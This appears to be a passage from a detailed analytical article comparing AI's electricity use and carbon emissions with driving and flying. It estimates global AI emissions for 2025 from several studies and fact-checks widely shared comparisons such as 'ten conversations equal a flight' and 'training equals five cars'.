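| Electricity after clean-power purchases | Driving after carbon offsets | Flying after offsets or cleaner fuel the passenger has paid for |

Including fuel production in both the AI and car figures changes the result very little. Hausfather's year of AI use equals 1,080 miles of driving if both figures cover only burnt fuel, and 1,010 miles if both include fuel production. Including fuel production only for AI gives 1,270 miles, and including it only for the car gives 870. The first of these mismatched results is nearly 50% higher than the second, although the arithmetic in each is correct.

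Training has no good counterpart in transport. The closest would be the design and testing of a car or an aircraft, which standard emission factors leave out. A comparison that includes training should therefore also show the result without it.

Savings from sustainable aviation fuel belong in a second result, as does the market-based figure for AI. Google leaves the reductions EASA reports for this fuel out of its main estimate and shows them separately, according to its *How emissions are estimated*.

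The rule also applies to the choice of grid. Hausfather writes that his AI use emits about half as much as driving an electric car 11,500 miles in California. He assumes 0.30 kWh per mile, so the car would use 3,450 kWh, about three times as much electricity as his agents. The gap in emissions is smaller because he uses California's cleaner grid for the car and the US average for AI. With the same grid for both, his AI use would emit about a third as much as the car. His method suits a Californian whose requests go to data centres elsewhere, while using a single grid isolates the difference in electricity use.

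### The flight with fuel production and non-CO2 effects

Producing the fuel adds about 69 kilograms to the 322, using the factor in Climatiq's *Kerosene-type jet fuel*. DESNZ applies the 1.7 multiplier for non-CO2 effects only to the CO2 from burning the fuel:

322 kg × 1.7 + 69 kg = 616 kg of CO2e

Multiplying the whole 391 kilograms by 1.7 would give 665, which is 8 per cent too high, because part of the 391 comes from producing the fuel on the ground, which doesn't create contrails.

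Including fuel production raises the footprint of Hausfather's year of AI use from 434 to 507 kilograms. Dividing that by 616 kilograms per flight gives 0.8 flights, down from 1.3. The number of text prompts that equal one flight rises from 3.4 million to 5.5 million.

The rule is to count the same effects for both activities. This adds non-CO2 effects to the flight but nothing comparable to AI, because data centres don't make contrails. Leaving these effects out would make the two calculations look alike but omit a large part of the flight's warming.

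DESNZ lists multipliers from 1.0 to 4.0 and describes the choice of time period as a policy decision, not a scientific one. With fuel production included on both sides, Hausfather's year equals 1.3 flights at a multiplier of 1.0 and 0.4 flights at 4.0.

The 322-kilogram figure may also be too low. DESNZ's factor for an economy seat between countries outside the UK is 59.1 grams of CO2 per passenger-kilometre, before an 8 per cent allowance for indirect routes. With that allowance, a 5,830-kilometre flight emits 372 kilograms. Hausfather equates his 370 kilograms with about half of an economy return flight between San Francisco and New York, using ICAO's method and counting only CO2. That route is some 1,700 kilometres shorter than New York to Paris, so his comparison also suggests a figure higher than 322 kilograms.

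At the same rate per kilometre, the flight to Paris would emit about 520 kilograms, and Hausfather's year would equal 0.8 flights even without counting the flight's non-CO2 effects. The actual rate may differ because the two routes use different aircraft and carry different amounts of freight. Anyone publishing a comparison should check the route in ICAO's 2026 calculator and give the date of the result.

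### Which input matters most

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The table shows how far each change moves the result from Hausfather's 1.3 flights.

| Input changed | Range tried | Flights per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of use | 100 text prompts a day to 3.0 kWh of agentic use a day | 0.01 to 1.3 | 125 |
| Grid, between countries | France (43 g per kWh) to India (695 g) | 0.15 to 2.4 | 16 |
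| Energy estimate for the same agentic use | 1.2 to 5.9 kWh a day | 0.5 to 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Grid, within the United States | 110 to 514 g per kWh | 0.4 to 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Cabin class | First class to economy | 0.3 to 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Flight calculator | 1,000 to 322 kg per passenger | 0.4 to 1.3 | 3.1 |

The type of use matters far more than anything else. For a person who sends 100 text prompts a day, the total stays below a fiftieth of a flight with every flight calculator and national grid in the table. For a heavy user of agents, switching between grids within the United States can move a year's use from less than half a flight to more than one and a half, and changing the energy estimate can move it from about half a flight to more than two and a half.

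The cabin class row uses DESNZ's ratios, in which a first-class seat has four times the emissions of an economy seat and a business-class seat has 2.9 times. In comparisons with driving, the choice of car affects the result less than most of the inputs in the table. Hausfather's year of AI use produces the same emissions as driving about 1,700 miles in a car that gets 35 miles per gallon, or 730 miles in a pickup that gets 15.

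Users can often choose which model they use, though they usually can't choose the grid that powers it. Hausfather estimates from token prices that small models use perhaps five to seven times less energy per token than the most capable ones. If he could move half his tokens to small models without needing more tokens overall, his footprint would fall from 434 kilograms to about 250 to 260.

### Ranges and rounding

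Dividing 400 by 0.09504 gives 4,208.75 prompts per mile, but the evidence only supports an estimate of a few thousand. A short text request could plausibly use anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 Wh, which puts the answer between about 1,700 and 5,000.

Flight figures are no more exact. ICCT, a clean transport research group, compared booking sites' emissions estimates for flights between Los Angeles and New York. Google's estimate could be 17 to 41 per cent below the average of two other sites for the same flight. Those two sites both used atmosfair's model, but their figures for some flights still differed by about 8 per cent, so a third significant figure means little even when two sources share a method.

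Some of the spread in the sensitivity table comes from choices, such as the cabin class or whether to count contrails. An analyst can settle these by stating them. The rest is uncertainty, which belongs in the range. For Hausfather's year and an economy flight, counting only CO2 from burnt fuel, three uncertainties remain:

- His energy use could be higher or lower by a factor of about 2.2.
- The grid factor could differ by a factor of about 1.3, which runs from 305 to 515 grams per kilowatt-hour and covers the averages for American technology companies.
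- The flight could emit anywhere from 322 kilograms to the roughly 640 implied by atmosfair's rate, a factor of 1.4 on either side of 454.

Multiplying the three factors gives 4, but that assumes every input is wrong in the direction that moves the result furthest. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is

exp(√((ln 2.2)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.4)²)) ≈ 2.5

This is only slightly more than the factor for energy alone, so better grid or flight data would hardly narrow the range. The most useful new information would be the energy per token.

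Dividing 434 kilograms by the flight's 454 kilograms gives a central estimate of about one flight, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.4. The same method, with EPA's average car held fixed, gives about 1,000 miles, with a range of roughly 500 to 2,500. Both ranges assume that Hausfather keeps using agents as he did in those eight weeks.

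## Estimating AI's total emissions and setting them beside aviation and cars

Running AI probably caused 30 to 56 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025. That equals 3 to 6 per cent of the CO2 from the world's aircraft and 1 to 2 per cent of that from its passenger cars. Published totals and forecasts range from 20 million tonnes to more than a billion, mostly because they cover different years and because some count all data centres instead of AI alone or include hardware manufacturing.

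No company separates AI from the rest of its computing when it reports electricity use. De Vries-Gao checked eleven technology companies, including the largest buyers of AI hardware, and found none that did. Analysts therefore have to estimate the total from the number of AI chips in the world or from the data centers that house them.

### Starting from the chips

De Vries-Gao started from the chips. In earlier work he had estimated the power demand of all AI hardware from how much of it the supply chain could manufacture. His figures were 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and a projected 23 gigawatts at the end of 2025. He assumed that the hardware draws this power for all 8,760 hours of the year, on electricity that emits 396 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour:

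9.4 GW × 8,760 hours = 82 TWh, which emits 32.6 million tonnes

23 GW × 8,760 hours = 201 TWh, which emits 79.7 million tonnes

The two ends of the resulting range, 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for 2025, are based on AI's power demand at different dates, so the range is not a margin of error. The lower total would be right if demand had not grown during 2025, and the upper if all the hardware expected by December had already been running in January. If demand rose by the same amount each month, it averaged 16.2 gigawatts, which gives 142 TWh of electricity and 56 million tonnes of emissions. If it rose by the same percentage each month, the total is 53 million tonnes.

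A full margin of error would also have to include uncertainty in the inputs. De Vries-Gao notes that the carbon intensity of the grids supplying Apple, Google and Meta's American data centres ranges from 170 to 460 grams per kilowatt-hour. The 23 gigawatts is projected from manufacturing capacity, and a chip made in autumn may sit unused for months until a data centre has enough power to run it.

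News reports used different points in the range for different comparisons. The Irish Examiner's *AI boom has released same amount of CO2 in 2025* compared AI's emissions with New York City's in its headline and with "more than 8% of global aviation emissions" in its text. New York emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023, which is close to the middle of the range, but only the top of the range reaches 8 per cent of aviation emissions. The news site iAfrica applied both comparisons to "up to 80 million tonnes", which is one and a half times New York's emissions. Aviation emits about 950 million tonnes of CO2 a year, so the bottom of the range is 3.4 per cent of aviation emissions and the steady-growth total of 56 million tonnes is 5.9 per cent.

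### Starting from the buildings

Xie and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from company websites, permits, grid records and other public evidence, then looked for the ones built for AI. Of 451 candidate records, 181 had direct evidence of this, such as a named AI system on the site. The team trained a statistical model on those 181, using features such as power per rack and liquid cooling, to find similar sites among the rest. They gave borderline sites a weight between zero and one.

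For each site, they calculated a year's electricity as

8,760 hours × power × share of planned capacity realised × ramp-up × load factor × PUE

Ramp-up accounts for the time needed to fill a new building with working servers, and the load factor is the average load as a share of the maximum. PUE applies only if the power figure covers just the computing equipment. In its first year, a finished site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, a three-year ramp-up, a load factor of 0.6 and a PUE of 1.3 would use 100 × 8,760 × ⅓ × 0.6 × 1.3, or about 228,000 MWh. Multiplying 100 megawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year, without the other factors, gives nearly four times as much.

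Adding up the sites gives 57.2 TWh and 20.4 million tonnes of CO2e for 2024. The United States accounts for 70 per cent of the emissions. The total includes emissions from power plants that supply a site directly, but leaves out hardware and fuel production. It does not subtract anything for clean-power purchases.

Xie and colleagues' range of 19.3 to 21.0 million tonnes understates the uncertainty. It covers assumptions about load, efficiency and opening dates, but holds grid carbon intensities fixed and leaves out uncertainty about which sites count as AI. Errors in classifying sites could make the estimate too high or too low. The estimate counts a confirmed AI site in full even if it also hosts ordinary cloud computing, because the weights do not measure AI's share of a site's electricity. It may also entirely miss AI that runs in a general data centre with no public sign of it.

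### A range for 2025

The two methods agree more closely than their headline totals make it appear. Xie and colleagues' 57.2 TWh is equivalent to an average load of 6.5 gigawatts over 2024. De Vries-Gao's 9.4 gigawatts is the demand at the end of that year, after twelve months of growth. The IEA's estimate that AI used 15 per cent of data-centre electricity in 2024 comes to about 62 TWh, or 7.1 gigawatts on average.

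The methods give different estimates for 2025. The IEA reports 50 per cent growth for AI-focused data centres, and applying that to Xie and colleagues' total gives 86 TWh and about 31 million tonnes. Applying it to the IEA's share gives 93 TWh and 37 million tonnes. *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a 2026 study by the insurance group Allianz, estimates that AI uses 15 to 20 per cent of data-centre electricity. On the IEA's 2025 total of 485 TWh, that is 73 to 97 TWh, or 29 to 38 million tonnes.

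De Vries-Gao's projection implies 142 TWh, more than double either estimate for 2024. Companies may have installed chips more slowly than he expected, or the IEA's growth rate may not account for AI hardware in general-purpose buildings. His upper figure of 79.7 million tonnes is hard to reconcile with company accounts. Nine large technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, reported about 53 million tonnes from all their purchased electricity in their most recent reports, mostly for 2024. Emissions from AI companies that publish nothing would add to that total, but most of the 53 million tonnes came from non-AI computing.

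A range of 30 to 56 million tonnes is therefore reasonable for 2025, and the lower half is better supported. If AI's electricity use grows by another 25 to 50 per cent in 2026 and the power is equally carbon-intensive, the year's total will be between 38 and 84 million tonnes.

### Totals for all data centres

Most published totals cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, stream films and run payrolls. The IEA put their 2024 emissions from electricity at 182 million tonnes of CO2. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, by the German research institute Öko-Institut, estimates at least 170 million tonnes of CO2e for 2025, more than Germany's whole transport sector emits. According to Borenstein's *UN report*, a United Nations University report gives 448 TWh of electricity use and 208 million tons of emissions for 2025. Those are probably US short tons, in which case the total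 is 189 million tonnes.

These three totals are close because they all count emissions from electricity. Allianz also counted life-cycle emissions and estimated 286 million tonnes for 2025, 57 per cent above the IEA's figure.

Treating emissions from all data centres as AI emissions inflates the estimate several times over. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) puts the AI sector's emissions at 220 million tonnes in about 2020, a figure chosen from estimates of 38 to 330 million for all data centres. That is eleven times what Xie and colleagues found for AI sites in 2024, two years into the chatbot boom. Including hardware explains only a small part of the gap.

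#### The Harvard study of 403 American sites

A Harvard-led study that *Nature Sustainability* published in November 2026 also covers all computing. It estimates the electricity use and emissions of 403 very large American data centres from May 2024 to April 2025, leaving out hardware and cryptocurrency mining. The electricity estimate is easy to reproduce. Guidi and colleagues found an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts per site and assumed in their central case that sites run at 58 per cent of capacity:

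403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 TWh

With load factors from 48 to 70 per cent, the total runs from 68 to 99 TWh.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) put emissions at more than 52 million tonnes in its first draft in February 2026 and at 45 million in its June version. The published total is 25.7 million tonnes, about half the first estimate, as reported in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026). The June and November versions both use 82 TWh, so their totals differ only because the carbon intensity fell from 545 to about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. The lower value fits the study's own fuel mix. Any comparison that still uses 45 or 52 million tonnes, or 545 grams, needs correcting.

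The climate journalist Emily Atkin gives a figure of 31 million tonnes for the same study. This matches the highest load case, since 99 TWh at 313 grams per kilowatt-hour is 31 million tonnes. Guidi and colleagues compare their sample with an IEA-based figure of roughly 120 TWh for all very large American data centres, which would emit about 38 million tonnes at the same intensity. The gap is therefore probably smaller than Atkin suggests. She calls the 31 million figure a massive undercount because nobody knows how many such sites exist.

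LAist's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) describes the sample as the 400 largest data centres in the United States. The researchers included sites they could identify and verify from satellite images, so some larger ones may be missing.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

Xie and colleagues project that AI data centres will use about 250 TWh and emit 68.7 million tonnes in 2030 under current policies. If the world's grids followed a path to net zero by 2050, the same sites would emit 48.3 million. In both projections, four American campuses account for a fifth of the expected capacity.

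Other sources imply that AI will use more electricity. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple between 2025 and 2030, which would raise it from 93 TWh to about 280 TWh. Allianz says AI could approach 40 per cent of data-centre electricity use by the end of the decade, or 380 TWh of the 950 TWh that the IEA projects for all data centres. Generating 380 TWh would emit 105 million tonnes at Xie and colleagues' 2030 intensity of 275 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 150 million tonnes at today's 396 grams.

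The IEA projects that all data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly double the present level. The UN university expects them to use 935 TWh of electricity and emit 399 million tonnes as early as 2030, according to *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026). The two forecasts give almost the same electricity use for 2030 but imply different emissions per kilowatt-hour. The UN figures imply about 425 grams in both 2025 and 2030, so they include no shift to cleaner power. The IEA figures imply less than 370 grams by 2035, unless electricity use falls after 2030.

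Vanderbauwhede forecasts emissions of between 350 and 1,250 million tonnes in 2035, up from about 150 million in 2020. He attributes these to AI data centres, but he started from the IEA's scenarios for all data centres, and his curves begin at 250 TWh in 2020, before the chatbot boom. He also counts emissions from making servers and constructing buildings. At the top of his range, data centres use about 1,750 TWh. If the world's average carbon intensity falls by 2.5 per cent a year, the rate he reports, that electricity would emit about 590 million tonnes. Manufacturing and construction would have to account for the other 660 million, and his assumption that servers last only three years increases that part.

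Werner's "24 million cars" headline is based on a much larger near-term figure of 101.5 million tonnes a year, which covers the 60 largest American data centres under construction. That is twice what Xie and colleagues project for all American AI sites in 2030. In *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) separately estimate that AI servers in the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year between 2024 and 2030. Xie and colleagues' increase of 36 million tonnes falls inside that range.

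| Source | Year | What it counts | Hardware included | Million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 2024 | AI data centres | No | 20.4 |
| de Vries-Gao | 2025 | AI hardware in use | No | 32.6–79.7 |
| Edwards, on the Harvard study | 2024–25 | 403 US data centres, all computing | No | 25.7 |
| IEA, cited by de Vries-Gao | 2024 | All data centres | No | 182 |
| Allianz | 2025 | All data centres | Yes | 286 |
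| Xie and colleagues | 2030 | AI data centres | No | 68.7 |
| *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* | 2030 | All data centres | No | 399 |
| IEA | 2035 | All data centres | No | about 350 |
| Vanderbauwhede | 2035 | All data centres, labelled AI | Yes | 350–1,250 |

### AI beside aviation and cars

Aviation produced 2.5 per cent of the world's energy-related CO2, according to a 2023 IEA figure that Rottenberg and colleagues cite. The world total is about 38 billion tonnes a year, so aviation emits about 950 million tonnes. International flights account for a little over three fifths of that, or about 600 million tonnes. Passenger cars emit roughly 3 billion tonnes a year from their exhausts, and cars and vans together emit more than 3.5 billion. The totals for international flights and cars are round numbers that could be off by 10 to 20 per cent, but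 AI's total is more uncertain.

The table shows AI's emissions in 2025 as a percentage of each sector's, counting the same stages for AI as for the sector. Fuel production adds 17 per cent for AI, 21 per cent for flights and 25 per cent for cars. The 1.7 multiplier accounts for flights' non-CO2 effects. For hardware, the low estimate uses the 12 per cent implied by Google's prompt study, and the high estimate uses Allianz's 57 per cent for the whole life cycle.

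| What both sides count | AI (million tonnes) | All aviation | International aviation | Passenger cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning fuel | 30–56 | 3–6% | 5–9% | 1–2% |
| Also fuel production and non-CO2 effects | 35–66 | 2–4% | 3–6% | 1–2% |
| Also making hardware, aircraft and cars | 39–88 | 2–5% | 3–8% | 1–2% |
| All data centres in 2024, burning fuel | 182 | 19% | 30% | 6% |

Replacing AI with all data centres, as in the last row, changes the result more than any choice of stages does.

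Joshi writes that the AI boom is "potentially emitting more across its lifecycle than all international aviation". Present totals do not support that. Even the high life-cycle estimate for AI, 88 million tonnes, is about a seventh of the CO2 from international flights, and Allianz's life-cycle total for all data centres is less than half of the flights' CO2. Counting the flights' other warming effects widens the gap. The claim could hold as a forecast, since the upper part of Vanderbauwhede's range for 2035 is well above international aviation's current emissions. It would depend on very fast growth, a large contribution from hardware, and a total that includes computing other than AI.

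### Why chatbot prompts do not add up to the total

In July 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, a year of them takes

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 ≈ 0.31 TWh

and emits about 120,000 tonnes of CO2. AI as a whole used somewhere between 86 and 142 TWh that year, so the world's most popular chatbot appears to account for less than half of one per cent.

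The prompt count is out of date, but a newer one would not close the gap. The IEA says major providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. Tripling the number of prompts gives 0.9 TWh. If 0.34 Wh is the median per prompt and the mean is 2.7 times the median, as in Garland and Heneghan's model, the total becomes 2.5 TWh. Doubling that to include rival chatbots gives 5 TWh, only 4 to 6 per cent of the electricity AI used in 2025. An error in that overall figure cannot explain the rest of the gap, because estimates of it differ by less than a factor of two.

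Coding agents, video generation and other heavy uses account for part of the gap. If 20 million people used coding agents as much as Couch does, at 312 kWh a year each, they would need 6.2 TWh a year, twenty times as much as the ChatGPT prompts. Generating 100 million videos a day at 100 Wh each would take 3.7 TWh a year. The numbers of users and videos are invented to show scale, since no public count exists. Businesses also send requests directly to the models through software, for example to sort documents or answer customers, and these are not counted among a chatbot's prompts.

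AI chips do a lot of work that few people think of as using AI, such as ranking search results, selecting posts and advertisements, recommending videos, translating text and filtering spam. These tasks already used large numbers of chips before ChatGPT existed.

Developing models uses much of the remaining electricity. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 7,200 MWh (0.007 TWh), but developers now use far larger sites and run many experiments for each model they release. Running one gigawatt of computing constantly for 90 days uses 2.2 TWh, as much as seven years of ChatGPT prompts at the 2025 rate. Idle chips also use electricity.

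### How much of AI's energy is inference

Nobody has published a current figure for inference's share of AI's electricity use worldwide. The best operator data are old. Google's engineers reported that inference used about three fifths of the company's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and training two fifths. Kim and colleagues' figure of more than 90 per cent is inference's share of the computing over one language model's life. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 went to research and training.

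These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Over its lifetime, a successful model may use most of its computing to answer requests, while its owner uses most of this year's computing to develop the next model. Newer training methods also make training harder to separate from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so the chips do the same work as in inference even though the model isn't answering customer requests.

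This evidence puts inference at between 40 and 90 per cent of AI's electricity use, and 60 per cent is a rough working figure. At 60 per cent of AI's 86 to 142 TWh, inference would have used 52 to 85 TWh in 2025. Even at 40 per cent of the lower total, it would have used 34 TWh, about a hundred times as much as the ChatGPT prompts. Training therefore cannot explain the whole gap between those prompts and AI's total, and most inference must be something other than short chats.

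### How total use rises while energy per task falls

Electricity use is the number of users, times the work each user asks for, times the energy per unit of work. The IEA's figures for the past year allow a rough breakdown. With three times as many users, at most a tenth of the energy per task and total use up by half, the work per user must have grown at least fivefold:

3 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.5

This is only an illustration, because the sites also train models and the user numbers cover only the major providers. But work per user could easily increase fivefold, since one agent task can take as much energy as a hundred short questions.

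A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total consumption rises. AI's efficiency gains have surely caused some rebound, since few companies could afford to run agents if each token still took as much energy as it did in 2023. But the rebound doesn't account for all of the rise in electricity use, because better models, marketing and heavy investment would have attracted users anyway.

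Data-centre companies buy as many chips as they can get and power, then try to keep them busy. When engineers halve the energy a request needs, the freed chips take on more requests, longer answers or another training run, and the site's electricity use hardly changes. In the short run, total consumption follows installed capacity, and the IEA says that cutting-edge AI sites more than tripled their capacity in 18 months. Axios reports that Google's data centres became more efficient in 2025 while the company's electricity use and emissions reached record levels. Its electricity use rose by more than a third in the year after the median Gemini prompt had become 33 times more efficient.

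Cleaner grids slow the growth in emissions without stopping it. Xie and colleagues project that between 2024 and 2030 AI's electricity use will grow 4.4-fold, or about 28 per cent a year, and its emissions 3.4-fold, or about 22 per cent a year. Emissions from AI data centres fall in only 6 of the 80 countries and US states they studied.

Company-wide emissions, which include hardware and offices, are growing at similar rates. Werner reports increases for 2025 of 16 per cent at Amazon, 18 per cent at Alphabet and 25 per cent at Microsoft.

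Aviation's emissions grow by perhaps 3 per cent in an ordinary year, and car emissions change little. Aviation may still be adding more tonnes each year than AI, however. Three per cent of aviation's 950 million tonnes is about 29 million, while a 50 per cent rise from Xie and colleagues' 2024 total for AI added about 10 million in 2025.

How soon AI's emissions could match those of international aviation depends almost entirely on how fast AI's emissions grow. If AI emitted 30 to 56 million tonnes in 2025 and its emissions grow by 22 per cent a year while aviation's grow by 3 per cent, AI would catch up between 2039 and 2043. At 50 per cent a year, it would catch up between 2031 and 2033. But if AI's electricity use also grew by 50 per cent a year, it would rise from 142 TWh in 2025 to nearly 1,080 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use.

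## Checking published comparisons

Readers can check most published comparisons with one or two divisions, because the article usually contains the figures needed. The four claims below all spread widely. One overstated the emissions from chatting with an AI by a factor of perhaps 200. Another made ChatGPT's total sound alarming, although the figure was far too low.

### Ten conversations a day and a flight to Paris

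A LinkedIn post from February 2025 claimed that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much CO2 as a flight from New York to Paris. The comparison appears to come from a November 2024 article in the French news outlet Vert. Science Feedback entered Vert's assumptions into EcoLogits, the life-cycle tool behind the estimate, and got the same result, about 992 kilograms a year for ten "small conversations" a day.

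Getting the same result confirmed only that Vert had used the tool correctly. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or energy use, so EcoLogits had to assume both, and anyone repeating the calculation would rely on the same assumptions. The tool comes with a warning that its estimates for closed models are less precise. The LinkedIn post also described its calculations as imperfect, but people who shared the claim could easily leave that out.

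The flight figure was also questionable. ICAO's calculator gives 322 kilograms for one passenger, so a year of conversations would equal three flights. The claim of one flight holds only with a calculator that gives about 1,000 kilograms, near the top of the range Science Feedback found. The flight and AI figures also cover different emissions, since ICAO counts only burnt fuel and EcoLogits counts a whole life cycle.

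That mismatch matters much less than the energy estimate. Dividing 992 kilograms by 3,650 conversations gives 272 grams each, as much as driving two thirds of a mile. EcoLogits estimated 55 Wh and 34.1 grams for writing a tweet with GPT-4. At the same ratio of emissions to energy, a small conversation would use about 440 Wh. The table shows how the year's total changes with the energy per conversation. The first two rows are EcoLogits' life-cycle results, and the others use 396 grams per kilowatt-hour.

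| Ten times a day for a year | Energy each time (Wh) | Emissions (kg) | Flights at 322 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small conversation, EcoLogits | about 440 | 992 | 3.1 |
| Tweet, EcoLogits | 55 | 124 | 0.4 |
| Ten prompts at the old estimate of 3 Wh | 30 | 43 | 0.1 |
| Ten prompts at Altman's 0.34 Wh | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| Hausfather's median Claude Code session | 600 | 867 | 2.7 |

Changing the task from a conversation to a tweet cuts the result to an eighth, and Science Feedback found the choice of task arbitrary. Altman's later energy figure, assuming ten prompts per conversation, gives 4.9 kilograms a year, about a two-hundredth of the original claim. At that rate, the user would need 66 years to match the flight's emissions. Altman's figure is for an average ChatGPT query in 2025 rather than GPT-4 in 2024, so some of the difference may be real progress. Even the old estimate of 3 Wh per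 prompt, which Epoch AI considers ten times too high, puts a year's use at only an eighth of the flight's emissions.

Ligozat told Science Feedback that the claim probably had the right order of magnitude. The later figures for ordinary chat do not support that. Her objection to multiplying the impact of one request has held up better, although she could not tell whether multiplying made the total too high or too low. Multiplying also carries any error in the estimate for one conversation into the yearly total.

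Converting the result into running time could have made a reader suspicious. An AI chip, with its share of the server and building, draws about one kilowatt, so 440 Wh would run it for 26 minutes. A chatbot answers within seconds or a few minutes, and its chips serve many people at once.

Ten long agent sessions a day, each as demanding as Hausfather's median session, would emit nearly the 992 kilograms that Vert attributed to short conversations.

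### ChatGPT and 260 transatlantic flights a month

In January 2025, Tech Brew's *ChatGPT produces CO2 equivalent of over 250 transatlantic flights monthly, study finds* reported on a study by KnownHost, a web-hosting company. The study estimated ChatGPT's emissions at 260,930 kilograms of CO2 a month, equal to 260 flights from New York to London. Fortune reprinted the story as *ChatGPT produces the same amount of CO2 emissions as 260 flights* (Crimmins, 2025).

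The story gives two other numbers, 1.59 grams of CO2 per page view and more than 164 million monthly users. Multiplying them gives:

1.59 g × 164 million = 260,760 kg

This is within 0.1 per cent of KnownHost's published total, which therefore amounts to one page view per ChatGPT user per month.

Tech Brew does not explain what the page-view figure measures. The unit is typical of website carbon calculators, which estimate the emissions from loading a page based mainly on the amount of data transferred. If KnownHost used one of these, its figure may leave out the emissions from running the model. That would also explain why Rytr, a small AI writing tool, scored 10.1 grams per page view in the same study, more than six times as much as ChatGPT. A page full of images could produce such a score whatever model the company used.

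For comparison, OpenAI's figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025 and Altman's 0.34 Wh per prompt give:

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 850 MWh a day, which emits about 337 tonnes

At that rate, ChatGPT would emit KnownHost's monthly total in about 19 hours. Traffic was lower in January, but even a tenth of the July traffic would produce about 1,000 tonnes a month, four times KnownHost's estimate. The 1.59 grams per page view is about 12 times the 0.135 grams per prompt that Altman's figure implies, but KnownHost's total is still lower because the number of page views is hundreds of times smaller than the number of prompts.

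The word "flights" was also misleading. Dividing 260,930 kilograms by 260 gives almost exactly one tonne per flight, which can only be one passenger's share, since an Airbus A330 emits about 129 tonnes on a similar route. The 260 passengers would fill about one aircraft, and the 261-tonne total is roughly what that aircraft emits on a round trip. A reader who pictured 260 aircraft crossing the Atlantic would overestimate the emissions by a factor of well over 100.

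### Training a model and five cars

The comparison of AI training with five cars was at first a correct description of one unusual case. In 2019 Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from developing several language models. Their highest estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tests many model designs to find the best one. They based it on a Google study that had used this method, and assumed typical hardware, an average data centre and average American electricity. According to *Misinformation by Omission*, the estimate was 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 tonnes.

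Dividing 284 tonnes by five gives about 57 tonnes for each car, including its fuel. That is about 12 years of driving at the EPA's figure of 4.6 tonnes a year, so the comparison with cars was reasonable if the 284-tonne figure was right.

In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues at Google published a figure of 3.2 tonnes for the same search, nearly 90 times lower than the estimate by Strubell's team. Google had run the search on a small stand-in for the full model, using more efficient chips and a more efficient data centre than Strubell's team had assumed. The corrected figure is less than one car emits in a year. Outsiders could not easily have known this from the original Google study, because an estimate can depend heavily on details that only the operator has.

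Readers made a separate mistake by treating the five-car estimate as a figure for training "an AI model", although the study's highest estimate was 24,000 times its lowest. Strubell and colleagues wrote for specialists, who would have known that an architecture search is rare and that developers expect to reuse its result. One of the researchers then posted a table with the estimate on Twitter. The post spread widely, and MIT Technology Review, Forbes and other outlets picked up the story.

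Training emissions vary widely between models, so any article that mentions "training a model" without naming the model has left out the most important fact. Correcting the 284 tonnes to 3.2 tonnes would not have solved this, because neither figure represents AI training in general.

Training some newer models has emitted far more than the disputed estimate. *Misinformation by Omission* cites Google's figure of 1,248 tonnes for training its Gemma models and Meta's 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 models. At 57 tonnes per car, these equal the emissions of about 22 and 200 cars. The five-car comparison is now too low for large language models and much too high for most small models that researchers train.

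People also kept repeating the figure after it was corrected. In *Misinformation by Omission* (April 2025), Luccioni, Strubell and two co-authors examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9 per cent still included it. A much more common claim, made in 53 per cent of the articles, was that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search. Only 5 per cent explicitly called for caution or more transparency.

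The 3 Wh figure has an equally weak origin, and the dozens of articles that repeat it add no independent evidence. Luccioni and her co-authors trace it to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Multiplying by the 0.3 Wh per search that Google published in 2009 gives 3 Wh. Hennessy did not work for OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old by then. Epoch AI instead describes the estimate as a calculation from assumed chips and model size, so even careful readers disagree about where the number came from.

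### Planned data centres and 24 million cars

In August 2026 several outlets reported that new American data centres would emit as much as 24 million cars. The figure comes from a Financial Times analysis of 60 of the largest sites that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta plan to build. OODA Loop's *Big Tech’s data centre boom poised to drive up carbon emissions* reproduces the main result, that the sites could emit 101.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year "once fully operational", based on the current mix of American power plants.

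The conversions are sound. Dividing the total of 101.5 million tonnes by 24 million cars gives 4.2 tonnes per car, close to EPA's values. The Financial Times also equated the total with 7 per cent of the American power sector's emissions. Fortune (2026) gives those emissions as about 1,485 million tonnes, which makes the share 6.8 per cent.

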